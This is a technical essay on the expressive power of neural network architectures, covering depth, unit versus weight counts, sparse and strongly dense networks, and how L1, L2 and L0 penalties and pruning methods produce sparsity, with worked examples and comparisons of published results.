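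Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks (1997), in *Size–Depth Tradeoffs for Threshold Circuits*, remove the assumption about weights. They show that in a network with n input bits and N threshold units, we can fix some of the bits so that every unit on the first level becomes constant, while about n/N² bits stay free. Repeating this level by level makes the output constant. Flipping any free bit changes parity, so a network that computes parity can have no free bits left at that point, which requires N to be at least (n/2)^(1/(2(d−1))) at depth d. The paper also shows that if the number of edges is proportional to n, parity needs a depth that grows at least like log log n, which earlier constructions achieve.

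The folds themselves show the value of depth in ReLU networks. Applying k folds to a single real input between 0 and 2^k produces a zigzag with 2^k straight pieces, which a strictly layered network can compute with 2k hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit bends the output at one point, so m units give at most m + 1 pieces. Ten folds therefore take 20 hidden units in ten layers, but 1,023 in a single hidden layer.

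The limit rises with more layers. On any stretch where all the earlier outputs are straight lines, a unit can add only one bend. A layer of m units therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most m + 1, and ℓ hidden layers give at most (m + 1)^ℓ. Skip connections don't change this, because the values they carry are also straight lines on those stretches. Twenty folds give 1,048,576 pieces from 40 hidden units, while a graph with two hidden layers of equal width would need at least 1,023 units per layer to match them. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the argument to approximation. For every k, there are networks with about k³ layers of constant width that a network with about k layers can approximate only if it has at least on the order of 2^k units.

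Rewriting a graph as dense layers preserves its longest path, so needing depth doesn't rule out dense layers, as long as there are enough of them.

### Counting units or counting weights

Once we leave out units that have no effect, a network with N hidden units, W nonzero weights, d inputs and k outputs satisfies

N ≤ W ≤ N² + (d + k)N + dk.

With one input, one output and 1,000 hidden units in two equal layers, W can be as large as 500 + 500 · 500 + 500 = 251,000. Allowing 1,000 units therefore permits a much larger network than allowing 1,000 weights. If the layers are dense and use ReLU, the limit on straight pieces is 501² = 251,001 with 500 units in each layer. 1,000 weights are enough for only 30 units in each layer, which lowers the limit to 31² = 961.

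Gribonval and colleagues prove how this difference affects approximation rates. If the error in approximating a function falls like n^(−α) when n counts weights, it falls at least that fast when n counts units. If it falls like n^(−α) when n counts units, the guaranteed rate when n counts weights is only n^(−α/2). With one hidden layer, both counts give the same classes of functions, because each hidden unit has at most d + k weights. With two or more hidden layers and a fixed depth, the classes differ for ReLU networks on bounded inputs.

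For smooth functions, the limit on how fast the error can fall depends on whether a network's size is measured in units or weights. Suppose a function has three continuous derivatives and is zero near the edge of its region but not everywhere. When a network with two hidden ReLU layers approximates it, the error cannot fall faster than about n^(−4) if n is the number of units, or n^(−2) if n is the number of weights. Counting only units makes a dense layer look efficient because it leaves out the layer's many connections.

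### The information in a mask

Now suppose that only nonzero weights count towards a network's size. If a network keeps 1,000 weights out of a million slots, there are C(1,000,000, 1,000) possible masks, or about 2^11,400. Specifying one mask takes about 11,400 bits, or 11.4 bits for each weight kept. If each weight is stored as a 16-bit number, the values take 16,000 bits, so the mask makes up about 40% of the description. The number of distinct choices is somewhat smaller, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes.

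One measure of what a network can compute is its VC dimension, the largest number of input points on which it can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers as its weights vary. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian, 2019) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is at most of order WL log W. It also constructs networks that reach order WL log(W/L). The upper bound depends on the graph only through W and L.

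That bound assumes a fixed graph. If training can also choose the mask, the number of answer patterns on any set of points grows by a factor of at most 2^11,400 in the example. A VC dimension of m requires all 2^m patterns on some set of m points, so the VC dimension is at most a constant multiple of the larger of 11,400 and the largest fixed-mask value. Choosing which of the million slots to use therefore adds some capacity, but much less than a million free weights could.

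The opposite approach is to fix a sparse graph before training, without regard to the task. Robinett and Kepner (2019), in *RadiX-Net*, build such graphs from number systems. In a decimal example, each layer has 1,000 units, numbered from 0 to 999. The first set of edges connects each unit to the ten units in the next layer whose numbers are 0 to 9 higher. The second set does the same with multiples of 10 from 0 to 90, and the third with multiples of 100 from 0 to 900. In every set, the numbering wraps round after 999. Exactly one path then joins each input to each output, though only 1% of the possible edges exist.

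At a fixed size, these graphs cannot represent every function that a dense one can. A single dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can represent any linear map between them, which takes a million independent numbers. The three sparse layers have only 30,000 weights, so they cannot represent every such map. Robinett and Kepner conjecture a weaker equivalence, in which sparse graphs with the same number of paths from every input to every output match the error rates of dense ones as layers are added.

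However, their formula for the conjecture takes the worst error over all continuous functions, including arbitrarily large ones, while their networks have bounded outputs. The worst error is therefore infinite for every network, dense or sparse, which makes the conjecture trivially true. A meaningful version would have to restrict the functions to some bounded class.

### Functions built from small parts

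A graph helps most when it matches the function's structure. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) studies functions built from smaller functions arranged in a DAG, each taking only a few inputs. A simple example is g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)). In the paper's definition, every edge runs from one level to the next, so even these graphs are strictly layered. The paper approximates such a function by replacing each node with a small ReLU network and keeping the weights between unrelated nodes at zero.

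Suppose a function combines 64 inputs in pairs through a binary tree with six levels, and each node is Lipschitz, which means that its output changes at most in proportion to the change in its inputs. In Huang and colleagues' theorem for compositional functions, halving the guaranteed error multiplies the required width by 2^2.5, or about 5.7. In their theorem for general Lipschitz functions of 64 variables, which assumes no tree structure, it multiplies the width by 2^64.5. These are guarantees for particular constructions, so other networks might need less width in either case. Huang and colleagues also derive a corresponding saving in training examples.

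Their size limit bounds the product of the layers' norms, not the number of units or weights. A layer's norm is essentially the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Zero weights add nothing to that sum, so the network can be arbitrarily wide as long as it meets the required minimum width.

Many functions have this form. Huang and colleagues cite Poggio and Fraser, and Danhofer and colleagues (2025), for the claim that every efficiently computable function does. One way to see why is to write out a computer's memory as a row of cells, with a new row for each step of the program. In a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the content of a cell after a step depends only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step, so a small circuit of logic gates can compute it. A program that takes T steps therefore becomes a circuit with on the order of T² gates,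 each a function of two inputs.

*Classes of Feedforward Neural Networks and Their Circuit Complexity* (Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Kern, 1992) gives the last step, which converts the circuit into a network. If negations occur only at the inputs, all the other gates are ANDs and ORs. We can then keep the circuit's graph, give every edge a weight of 1, and replace each AND with a threshold unit that switches on when its inputs sum to more than 1.5, and each OR with one that switches on when they sum to more than 0.5.

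This argument derives the graph from a program, though, and people usually train a network because they don't have a program. Without one, they know that a suitable sparse graph exists but not which graph it is. There can also be more than one. A tree of six exclusive-or nodes computes seven-bit parity, as do all the graphs in the table, and they differ in units, weights and depth. The graph that comes from a program may also be a poor choice, because it has at least as many levels as the program has steps. For two-input Lipschitz nodes on L levels, Huang and colleagues' error bound falls only like K^(−1/(6L)), where K is the limit on the product of norms. The exponent is −1/36 for six levels and −1/6,000 for a thousand.

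Small circuits can also compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. In a circuit with 20 input bits and 1,000 gates, describing each gate takes at most 24 bits, 4 for which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes and 20 for where its two inputs come from. The whole circuit therefore takes at most 24,000 bits to describe, so there are at most 2^24,000 such circuits. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 bits.

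## What is lost if the weights cannot be concentrated on a few connections?

A pass-through unit puts a weight of 1 on one connection and zero on all the others. Classical universal approximation theorems also let the weights take any value. They guarantee that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any ε > 0, some network stays within ε of the function at every input in that region. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) traces these theorems from Cybenko's 1989 proof for S-shaped activation functions to a 1993 proof by Leshno and colleagues that one hidden layer is enough with any continuous, non-polynomial activation function. The layer can be as wide and the weights as large as needed.

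Rauchwerger and colleagues prove that strongly dense networks are not universal approximators. If the depth and the weight limit are fixed and the network has enough inputs, there are functions it cannot approximate at any width. The latest version of the paper refers to "dense computational graphs" in its title, while a listing for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 has the same abstract under the title *Neural Networks With Dense Weights Are Not Universal Approximators*. In both titles, "dense" means that large weights are limited, but weights can still be zero.

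### The limit on each connection

Take a network with d₀ inputs, L weight matrices and d units in every hidden layer. After the first hidden layer, each hidden unit computes

hᵢ = ReLU( (1/(d(L + 2))) Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼhⱼ + bᵢ) ),

where the hⱼ are the outputs of the d units in the layer before. The first hidden layer has d₀ in place of d, and the output units leave out the ReLU. The network is B-strongly dense if every W and every b lies between −B and B, where B does not depend on d. Rauchwerger and colleagues call n = (L + 2)d the size of the network, so each connection passes on a share of order 1/n of the sending unit's output.

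The effective weight of a connection between hidden units is W/(d(L + 2)), which is at most C/d, where C = B/(L + 2). This limit falls as the layers get wider. The weights into a unit can add up to C, but only if all of them are at the limit. With L = 3, B = 10 and d = 1,000, C is 2 and no effective weight exceeds 0.002. A unit meant to copy one value from the previous layer therefore receives at most 0.002 times that value, and a unit copying that copy receives at most 0.000004 times the original value.

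Large groups of units can still carry a number forward. If half the units in a layer hold the same value, a unit in the next layer can give all of them the maximum weight and receive the value at full strength, since C/2 = 1. But a layer has room for only two such groups, however wide it is, and the layered version of the 100-unit graph needed to carry up to 99 separate values.

### Compressing any width to a bounded width

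The proof first represents the network as a picture on a unit square. We list the units layer by layer along two adjacent sides, and colour each point by the weight between its two units, divided by B. Each layer takes up an equal share of each side, so the inputs and outputs appear several times. The bias takes up one more share and must keep the value 1 throughout, which requires a weight of L + 2, so the theorem assumes B ≥ L + 2. Networks of every width then become functions on the same square, with values between −1 and 1, and each unit's sum becomes an integral.

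Rauchwerger and colleagues compare two pictures by the cut norm of their difference. This norm is the largest absolute value of the difference's integral over the points where a set of rows crosses a set of columns, taken over all choices of the two sets. For a picture of n × n random weights of +1 and −1, the cut norm is of order 1/√n, because the signs nearly cancel over every large block. If two pictures differ by δ in this norm, the networks' outputs differ by at most (L + 2)k(2B)^L·δ, where k is the number of outputs.

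The weak regularity lemma, which Frieze and Kannan published in 1999, limits how complicated a picture needs to be. For any accuracy ε, we can sort the units into 2^(2⌈1/ε²⌉) groups and replace each weight by the average for its pair of groups, changing the picture by at most ε in the cut norm. The number of groups does not depend on the number of units. All the units in a group now do the same thing, so a narrower network with fewer copies of each can replace the original. With some further work, we can also keep the layers separate and make the groups equal in size. Every strongly dense network, however wide, is therefore within ε of one whose width depends only on ε, B, L and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

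The last step shows that a network of bounded width has too few weights. Take the corners of the cube [0, 1]^d₀, of which there are 2^d₀. For any selection of corners, there is a function that equals 3/8 at the selected corners and 0 at the others, and never changes by more than the largest change in any input. A network within 1/8 of this function outputs at least 1/4 at the selected corners and at most 1/8 at the rest, so a threshold of 3/16 recovers the selection. A design that can approximate all these functions therefore has a VC dimension of at least 2^d₀. Since the VC dimension is at most a constant c times the square of the number of weights and biases, that number must grow exponentially with d₀. (The paper uses the weaker figure (4/3)^d₀.)

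The compressed network's width grows only in proportion to d₀, so with enough inputs, networks of this kind cannot approximate all the functions to within 1/8. If strongly dense networks were universal, each function would have a strongly dense network within 1/16 of it. The compressed version would be within 1/16 of that network, and therefore within 1/8 of the function, which is a contradiction.

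### Eighteen billion inputs

The theorem applies when

d₀ ≥ 17 log₂(√c · L³(L + 2)²k⁴(2B)^(2L)) + 17 · 2¹⁴(L + 2)²k²(2B)^(2L) + 306.

The smallest values the theorem allows are L = 2, k = 1 and B = 4, which means one hidden layer, one output and C = 1. The middle term is then 17 · 2¹⁴ · 16 · 8⁴ = 17 · 2³⁰ = 18,253,611,008. The other two terms add 629 + 8.5 log₂ c, which is negligible even if c is a million. The network would therefore need more than 18 billion inputs, equivalent to about 500 12-megapixel colour photographs of 36 million numbers each. With L = 3 and B = 5, the requirement rises to 7 trillion inputs. The theorem therefore does not apply to networks of ordinary input size.

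However, these numbers come from the method of proof. In the smallest case, the regularity lemma gives a compressed width of d₀ · 2^536,870,928, a number with about 162 million digits. Rauchwerger and colleagues reject the simpler idea of keeping a random sample of the hidden units, arguing that each sample might fail for some input. But for one hidden layer, a standard argument from probability theory (symmetrisation) shows that the worst error over all inputs, averaged over random samples of s units, is at most 8C²/√s. With C = 1, some sample of 16,384 units is therefore accurate to 1/16 on every input, whatever the original width. Using this figure in the rest of the proof reduces the required number of inputs from billions to dozens.

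There is an even shorter route. Let the target be f(x) = x₁, the first input. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 changes each unit in the first hidden layer by at most C/d₀, and each later layer multiplies the change by at most C. The output changes by at most C^L/d₀, while the target changes by 1, so at one of the two points the error is at least

½(1 − C^L/d₀).

With C = 1 and two inputs, that is 1/4. Whenever the theorem's condition holds, d₀ is far larger than C^L, so this one function is enough to prove the theorem. Without the limit, a single ReLU unit with a weight of 1 on x₁ computes the function exactly on these inputs. A strongly dense network loses the ability to single out one input among many.

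### Density and total weight

Failure to approximate x₁ is a cost of density, because a network could compute it with the same total weight on one connection. Other functions are out of reach because the total itself is limited. Take one input between 0 and 1 and the function

|x − ½| = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x).

The two output weights add up to 2, which exceeds the limit of C = 1 for L = 2 and B = 4. No other choice of weights within the limit works either, which follows from the value of f(0) − 2f(½) + f(1). This value is 1 for the target, but at most ½ for a ReLU unit whose input weight is at most 1, and therefore at most ½ for any combination of such units whose output weights total 1. The error must therefore be at least 1/8 at one of the three points. Concentrating the weights doesn't help, because the calculation uses only their total.

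*Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2022) proves a general result of this kind, which applies whether the weights are spread out or concentrated. The condition uses the largest total of absolute weights, including the bias, that enters any one unit in each layer. The product of these totals over the layers must be at most K, with totals below 1 in the hidden layers counted as 1. With d₀ > 2 inputs, the worst error over all suitably bounded Lipschitz functions is then at least of order (K√L)^(−2/(d₀ − 2)), at any width. Strongly dense networks satisfy the condition with K = (2C)^L whenever B ≥ L + 2, so for any fixed depth and B they already fail with three inputs.

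The argument uses a grid of N^d₀ points, where d₀ is the number of inputs. A Lipschitz function can follow any pattern of plus and minus signs on the grid, with heights of order 1/N. When the signs are random, the best average agreement any network in the class can achieve is at most of order K/N^(d₀/2), however wide the network is. With three inputs, this limit is of order K/N^1.5, which falls below 1/N once the grid is fine enough, and the networks then cannot follow the pattern. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) shows that the limit holds for any activation function that never increases the distance between two numbers.

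If B can depend on the function, density no longer prevents approximation. In any layered ReLU network, we can replace each of the m units in a hidden layer with d/m identical copies and divide the outgoing weights by d/m. An outgoing weight w becomes wm/d, which is within the limit C/d as long as C ≥ m|w|. This condition doesn't depend on d, so the layer can be as wide as we like. For |x − ½|, B = 8 is enough. For the function that returns one pixel, x₁, of the 784 in a 28 × 28 image, B = 112 is enough with one hidden layer, in which every unit outputs x₁/28 and the output unit multiplies their average by 28.

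Rauchwerger and colleagues describe dense networks as "fundamentally less expressive than their sparse counterpart". This is correct for x₁ at a fixed B, but their abstract also presents sparse connectivity as necessary for true universality. The copying argument shows that it isn't necessary if B can grow, and the theorem of Jiao, Wang and Yang shows that it isn't sufficient if the total weight cannot grow. An ordinary dense architecture has no such limit. A later passage in the 2026 paper more accurately says that the results "refine – rather than contradict" the classical theorems.

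In a footnote, Rauchwerger and colleagues leave open whether there is a constant C > 1 for which networks are universal when the absolute weights into each unit total less than C. Any C > 1 works if depth is unlimited, but the 2022 bound rules this out for networks of fixed depth with more than two inputs. For the unlimited case, we can start with Jiao, Wang and Yang's method of rescaling a ReLU network so that only its output weights are large. We can then add layers of pass-through units that each multiply their value by a fixed number between 1 and C, and divide the output weights by the total gain. These extra layers rely on concentrated weights, which a strongly dense network cannot have.

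### Weight decay and normalisation

Rauchwerger and colleagues remark that weight decay and layer normalisation often enforce density in practice, but they offer no proof or experiment. Neither technique imposes the limit in their definition.

Weight decay shrinks weights without capping them. Suppose a network computes x₁ with one hidden unit whose input and output weights are both 1. The squared weights add up to 2. They also add up to 2 if the network uses 10,000 identical units with input and output weights of 0.01, so the penalty does not favour spreading the computation over more units. Even these smaller output weights exceed the limit, which is 0.0001 when C = 1. Weights on the other inputs would only add to the penalty, so weight decay pushes them towards zero and leaves each unit's weight concentrated on x₁.

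Ordinary networks don't start out strongly dense either. A common way to initialise ReLU networks is to draw random weights with variance 2/d. At a width of 10,000, the typical weight size is 0.014, about 140 times the limit for C = 1, and this ratio grows with the square root of the width.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If we multiply all the layer's incoming weights and biases by ten, the normalised values stay the same, so layer normalisation does not bound the weights. It also enlarges small signals, which counteracts the shrinkage that makes strongly dense networks weak.

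Methods that limit how fast a network's output can change come closer. Engineers use them to protect networks against small, malicious changes to the input. Jiao, Wang and Yang note that these methods often restrict the size of the weights and greatly reduce what the network can express. One of their examples is spectral normalisation, which limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any list of inputs. A matrix that copies every value doesn't stretch its inputs, so even this method allows pass-through units.

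## Which penalties set weights to zero, and which only shrink them?

A dense architecture can represent every sparse network that fits inside it, but training on the error alone gives no reason to set the unneeded weights to zero. A penalty can supply one. If E(w) is the training error and λ sets the strength of the penalty, the three standard objectives are:

- L2: minimise E(w) + (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²
- L1: minimise E(w) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|
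- L0: minimise E(w) + λ · (number of nonzero wⱼ)

### One weight

Suppose there is only one weight and the error is ½(w − a)², so that training without a penalty gives w = a.

Under L2, the derivative is (w − a) + λw, which is zero at w = a/(1 + λ). Every weight shrinks by the same proportion, and none reaches zero unless a was already zero.

Under L1, the derivative for positive w is (w − a) + λ, where a is the weight's best value without the penalty. This derivative is zero at w = a − λ. If a lies between −λ and λ, moving w away from zero raises the penalty by λ per unit and lowers the error by at most |a| per unit, so the best w is exactly zero. This rule, called soft thresholding, moves each weight towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if it is already within λ of it.

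L0 adds λ to the loss for a nonzero weight of any size, so the minimum is either at w = a, where the loss is λ, or at w = 0, where it is a²/2. The weight stays at a, without shrinking, if a² > 2λ.

| Penalty | Best w | a = 2, λ = 0.5 | a = 0.3, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | a/(1 + λ) | 1.33 | 0.2 |
| L1 | a moved towards 0 by λ | 1.5 | 0 |
| L0 | a if a² > 2λ, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 |

The same λ has different effects in different rows. With λ = 0.5, L1 sets a weight to zero if its target is below 0.5, and L0 does so if its target is below 1.

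Gradient descent may not reach these best values. With L1, it can repeatedly overshoot zero because the penalty's slope jumps from −λ to λ there. With a = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.015 in eight steps, overshoots to −0.006, returns to 0.074 and keeps moving between about −0.02 and 0.08. The usual fix is a proximal step, which takes a gradient step on the error alone and then applies soft thresholding. In the example, this brings the weight to exactly zero on the ninth step and keeps it there. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that L1 without the proximal step also gives small weights instead of zeros in networks that learn their activation functions.

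### Weight decay on a product

L2 never zeroes a single weight, but it can zero a product of two. Write w = uv and penalise the squares of u and v. Since

(u² + v²)/2 − |uv| = (|u| − |v|)²/2 ≥ 0,

the least value of (u² + v²)/2 for a given product w is |w|, which it reaches when |u| = |v|. Minimising ½(uv − a)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²) therefore gives the same product as L1. For a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the product is 1.5 and both factors are about 1.22. For a = 0.3, both factors are zero.

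This objective has no corner, so gradient descent no longer bounces. With a = 0.3 and the same step size as before, starting from two equal factors with a product of 0.3, the product drops below a billionth within 500 steps. It never becomes exactly zero, but a tiny cut-off will then remove it. An ordinary weight can still have a nonzero derivative at zero, but a connection made of two factors cannot recover once both are exactly zero. Apart from the penalty term, the derivative with respect to each factor is proportional to the other factor, so neither moves.

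A hidden ReLU unit already has this product form. Its contribution to the output is v·ReLU(u · x), where u is now the list of incoming weights. Multiplying u by a positive number c and dividing v by c leaves the function unchanged, so the least possible penalty for the unit is ‖u‖·|v|, where ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in u. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proved that weight decay on both layers of such a network is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the output weights, with each ‖u‖ limited to 1. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) showed that the result still holds when each unit has a bias that the penalty excludes.

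In the exclusive-or network with skip connections, for example, the squares of the hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights add up to 6. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 1.19 and dividing the outgoing weight by 1.19 reduces the sum to 5.66 without changing the function. Minimising the penalty balances the weights in this way, and the balanced penalty grows in proportion to the unit's contribution rather than to its square. If a unit reduces the error by less than the penalty it adds, its weights therefore go to zero.

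L1 penalties also limit how many hidden units a solution needs. With n training examples, there is an optimal solution that uses at most n + 1 hidden units, however wide the layer is. Other optimal solutions may use more, because splitting a unit into identical copies does not change the penalty.

Weight decay does not set individual weights to zero within a surviving unit. Incoming weights of (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same ‖u‖, so weight decay penalises them equally, even though the second list is sparser. With several outputs, the penalty on each unit's outgoing weights also depends only on their overall size, and training keeps or removes them as a group.

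### More than two factors

To make L2 act on individual weights, we can split each weight into factors. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) replaces each weight with a product of D trainable numbers, applies ordinary weight decay to them, and multiplies them back together after training. The average of the D squared factors is at least |w|^(2/D), with equality when all the factors have the same size. The paper proves that the factorised problem has the same local and global minima as the original network with the penalty λΣ|wⱼ|^(2/D). Two factors give the L1 penalty, and more factors give a penalty closer to L0. In the one-weight example with a = 2, the best weight rises from 1.5 with two factors to 1.72 with three and 1.81 with four. With a = 0.3, the best weight is still zero.

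Training becomes more delicate with three or more factors, because the penalty is then infinitely steep at w = 0. This makes zero a local minimum for every weight, however useful the weight might be at a larger value. Ordinary initialisation starts many weights too close to zero. If each of four factors has a typical size of 0.05, for example, their product is about 0.000006. Kolb and colleagues choose the spread of the factors so that the product has the usual variance of an initial weight, and they exclude starting values that are very small or very large. The learning rate also has to be large at first. With a small one, a four-factor network reached the same accuracy as a network with 99.4% of its weights at zero, but did not become sparse itself.

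On a small network for classifying pictures of clothing, plain L1 needed twice as many weights to reach 80% accuracy as the two-factor network and three times as many as the three-factor one, even after its smallest weights were removed. With plain L1, gradient descent therefore found weights that were harder to prune, so choosing a cut-off does not fully fix the problem.

Larger tests on image classification measured how far each method could compress a network before its accuracy fell more than ten percentage points below the dense original's. A compression ratio of 100 means that one weight in 100 remains.

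| Method | VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 939 | 1,169 | 99 |
| Three factors | 1,014 | 1,456 | 161 |
| Four factors | 675 | 1,161 | 113 |
| Removing the smallest weights after training | 68 | 484 | 133 |
| SynFlow, which prunes before training | 218 | 721 | 71 |

Three factors did best in all three tests, but their lead over simple pruning was small on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest test. When the allowed loss was five points instead of ten, the ratios there were 67 for three factors, 60 for simple pruning and 13 for four factors. Most users would also not accept a loss of ten points.

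### Penalising the count itself

L0 is the most direct penalty for sparsity, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to decide which weights to change. Trying every mask is infeasible for large networks, because p weights have 2^p masks.

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) attaches a random gate to each weight or group of weights. Each gate is open with probability π, and training adjusts π along with the weight. The expected number of nonzero weights is the sum of these probabilities, which is smooth in π. In the one-weight example with λ = 0.5, the weight behind the gate can stay at a, so the expected penalised loss is (1 − π)a²/2 + 0.5π. This is 2 − 1.5π for a = 2, which is lowest at π = 1, and 0.045 + 0.455π for a = 0.3, which is lowest at π = 0. The best gates are therefore always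 open or always closed, and the open ones do not shrink their weights.

The error still has no usable derivative with respect to a gate that only switches on and off. Louizos and colleagues instead draw a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution that training can shift, stretch its range to −0.1 to 1.1, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The gate can then be exactly 0 or exactly 1, but for a fixed random draw its value changes continuously as the distribution shifts. After training, a formula without noise sets the gate's final value.

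With one gate per unit, the method cut a handwritten-digit network from 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 219 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100, with an error of 1.4%. Three earlier methods left fewer units in both hidden layers, but each had an error of 1.8%.

The gates were much less reliable on large networks. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, ran more than 4,000 experiments on a translation model and on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Across hundreds of attempts on ResNet-50, the gates either removed nothing or reduced accuracy to that of guessing. One problem they identified is that a gate can often be closed during training yet open in the final network. Under the gate formula, with the settings that Louizos and colleagues used, a gate is closed in the final network only if it was at zero in at least 69%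 of the training draws.

The simplest alternative is to remove the weights with the smallest magnitudes. In the gradual version that Gale and colleagues tested, the share of zeros rises on a schedule during training, and a removed weight can return if its gradient makes it large enough. On the translation model, gates gave better results at low and moderate sparsity, but gradual pruning did better at high sparsity and trained 1.24 times as fast.

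Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, later made the gates work on ResNet-50. They raised the gates' learning rate and turned off weight decay for them. They also replaced the fixed λ with a target for the share of open gates. The penalty per open gate rises while the network exceeds its target and drops to zero once the network meets it. They compared this with removing the smallest filters (the groups of weights that make up an image network's units) and then training for another 20 passes through the data. Both methods used the same target in every layer. The unpruned network had an error of 23.9%.

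| Share of units kept | Error with gates | Error with magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.97% | 24.68% |
| 70% | 26.98% | 26.14% |
| 50% | 27.89% | 29.16% |
| 30% | 31.71% | 34.74% |

The gates did better only at the two higher levels of pruning. The pruning was also done all at once, which is weaker than gradual pruning, so the result does not overturn the earlier finding of Gale and colleagues.

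Noise is still a problem for gates. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* reports that they can be erratic in large networks and hard to tune. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), which models how materials respond to loads, uses random gates only for the first pass of training and noise-free ones after that. Magnitude pruning is still widely used. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* reports that, after retraining, it often matches more sophisticated methods. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of magnitude pruning to train language models from scratch, keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every update.

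Magnitude pruning still benefits from a penalty. If a pixel at the edge of a digit image is always 0, its weights get no gradient from the error. Without a penalty, they keep their random starting values, and pruning may keep them while removing smaller weights that help reduce the error. If weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.2% per update, as in the 1986 experiment of Rumelhart and colleagues, the pixel's weights lose more than 99% of their size in 3,000 updates.

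L2 can prepare a network for pruning better than L1. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) trained networks of about 50,000 weights with each penalty and then pruned them step by step. At a strength of 10⁻⁴, L2 raised the median percentage error by 0.50% and L1 by 8.39%. The same strength doesn't have an equivalent effect under both penalties, so it is fairer to compare the best trade-off each achieved across all three strengths. L2 also matched or beat L1 on that comparison. The ranking may not carry over to other tasks, because these were small networks fitting a simple surface, trained so that another program could optimise over them.

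### When L1 picks the wrong inputs

A sparse network can have low error without having the structure that produced the data. Linear regression with an L1 penalty, known as the lasso, is simple enough that we can work out exactly when it fails to recover that structure.

The lasso can include an irrelevant input even with unlimited data and no noise. For example, let y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and let a third input, x₃, have a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is half the average squared difference between y and the prediction. If the lasso used only x₁ and x₂, their weights would be 1 − λ, leaving a residual of λ(x₁ + x₂). The covariance of x₃ with this residual is 1.2λ. The lasso therefore includes x₃, because giving it a small positive weight reduces the error at a rate of 1.2λ and increases the penalty at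 a rate of only λ.

With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.986, 0.986 and 0.007. No value of λ selects the right pair, because lowering λ shrinks the false input's weight without removing it, and raising λ far enough removes the two true inputs before the false one.

The general rule is called the irrepresentable condition. An ordinary regression of the false input on the true ones gives a coefficient for each true input. Each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of the corresponding true weight, and the lasso can keep the false input out if the products add up to a number strictly between −1 and 1. Here the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If y were x₁ − x₂ instead, the sum would be 0 and the lasso would find the right pair, so correlation alone does not cause the failure.

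The best solution under L0 would use only x₁ and x₂ for any λ below 0.28, because no other pair of inputs fits exactly. But finding it requires a search over subsets, and gates trained by gradient descent aren't guaranteed to find it. Splitting the weights into two factors doesn't help either, because the minima are the same as those of L1.

If two inputs are exact copies, no method can identify which one affects the output. L0 keeps either one and drops the other. The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split between them, while L2 splits it equally because two weights of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. With near copies, L1 tends to keep whichever fits the sample better, so the choice may change with a new sample.

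When the data are noisy, a λ large enough to exclude every irrelevant input also shrinks the true weights and can remove small ones. If the noise in y has standard deviation σ and there are n examples, an irrelevant input has a chance covariance with the noise of about σ/√n. Among p irrelevant inputs, the largest is about σ√(2 ln p / n), and λ has to exceed this to exclude them all. For σ = 1 and p = 1,000, this threshold is 0.037 with 10,000 examples and 0.37 with 100. True weights smaller than the threshold are likely to be lost, and larger ones shrink by at least that much. Refitting the selected weights without the penalty undoes the shrinkage. Without refitting, the λ that gives the lowest prediction error is usually too small to exclude every irrelevant input.

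The L0 penalty has standard choices for its strength, λ. Louizos and colleagues point out that two classical criteria for comparing statistical models, AIC and BIC, are special cases of the L0 objective. If the error is the average negative log-likelihood over N examples, AIC corresponds to λ = 1/N and BIC to λ = (ln N)/(2N). In their digit experiment, Louizos and colleagues used a tenth of the AIC value, λ = 0.1/N, so they were evidently trying to compress the network with little loss rather than test statistically which weights are real.

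In deep networks, even the amount of sparsity is hard to predict from λ. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with the original gate penalty, more than 80% of the gates stayed open while λ rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the open share suddenly fell below 40%. The lasso condition does not carry over directly, because the inputs to a later layer are hidden units that change during training. These units are also often correlated, so there is little reason to expect selection to be easier.

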